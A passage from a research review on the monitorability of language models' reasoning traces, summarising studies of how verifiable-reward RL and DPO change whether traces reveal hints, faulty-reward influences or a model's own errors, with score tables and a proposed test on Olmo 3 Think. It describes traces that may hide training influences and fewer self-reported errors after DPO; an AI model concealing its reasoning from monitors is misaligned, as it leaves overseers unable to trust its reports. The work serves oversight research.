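Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that traces become more informative. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with verifiable rewards on mathematics, programming, science or instruction-following, and on mixtures of these. They measured monitorability mainly with hints in the prompt. These are the highest scores each model reached:

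| Training data | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| Everything except instruction-following | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| Everything together | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| Everything else first, then instruction-following | 0.639 | 0.566 |

Adding instruction-following data helped both models, although on its own it wasn't enough for the smaller one. Training for the last row ran for 1,200 steps, compared with 800 for the others, which may account for part of its lead. Science data did little, and in Qwen3-4B it slightly lowered monitorability on science questions and significantly lowered it on programming.

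Most of the improvement in monitorability came within the first 300 steps, as in OpenAI's runs. After that, models trained only on mathematics lost a little of it. Higher accuracy didn't reliably bring higher monitorability, and allowing longer traces during training sometimes raised accuracy but reduced the gain in monitorability.

Xiong and colleagues link the gains to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depend more on the trace. A model that attends closely to its prompt is more likely to mention a hint in it, so higher scores might not mean that the model is more open about influences from its training, such as the faulty rewards in Yan and Hewitt's experiments.

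### No direct test of DPO on long traces

No published study seems to have measured the monitorability of long reasoning traces before and after DPO. The available studies come close in different ways:

| Study | Type of training | Did the reward or label depend on the trace? | Closeness to pairwise training on traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two large runs | Reinforcement learning | Not by design | Distant: long traces, but no comparison of traces |
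| OpenAI's accident (Redwood Research) | Reinforcement learning with language-model graders | Graders could see it | Moderate: a learned judge, but a small share of training |
| Anthropic's accident | Reinforcement learning, partly with preference models | Reward code could see it | Fairly close: preference scores on real traces, but no measured effect |
| Yan and Hewitt | Reinforcement learning with programmed rewards | No | Distant: copies known biases of raters, but without pairs |
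| Xiong and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | No | Distant: no preferences at all |

Two studies used DPO on reasoning, but neither measured monitorability. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled several short traces for each question from ordinary chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each trace for faithfulness, meaning whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, and paired the most faithful trace with the least faithful. They then trained the models on these pairs with DPO, or on the most faithful traces alone with SFT.

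One measure replaces the trace with meaningless filler and checks how much less probable the model's answer becomes. Another makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and checks whether the answer changes. Training for one kind of measure usually improved the other kind too, but the gains were small. On one dataset, training for the filler measure raised the unlearning measure by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the measures that tamper with the trace, training for one improved another in only 45 of 72 combinations on the first dataset and 51 of 72 on the second.

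Sun and colleagues show that training on preference pairs can make traces somewhat more faithful when developers choose the pairs for that purpose. Pairs chosen for correct answers, length or the strength of the model that wrote them might leave faithfulness unchanged or reduce it.

Before DPO, the model in *Forward versus Backward* (2026) correctly flagged 67.8% of its own errors when it checked its work. After DPO on reasoning, that share fell to 44.7% or 46.3%, depending on the kind of reasoning in the pairs. A monitor that relies on a model's admissions of doubt would have less information. But the trained models were also more accurate, so the errors that remained may have been harder to notice.

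Researchers can already run a direct test with public materials. Ettinger and colleagues released versions of Olmo 3 Think from before and after its preference stage, and Guan and colleagues released most of OpenAI's datasets and the code for the score. Researchers could run the same tests on both versions and compare traces of equal length, since length alone can change the score. They could then repeat the preference stage with pairs matched for length and style to find out which feature of the pairs was responsible for any difference.
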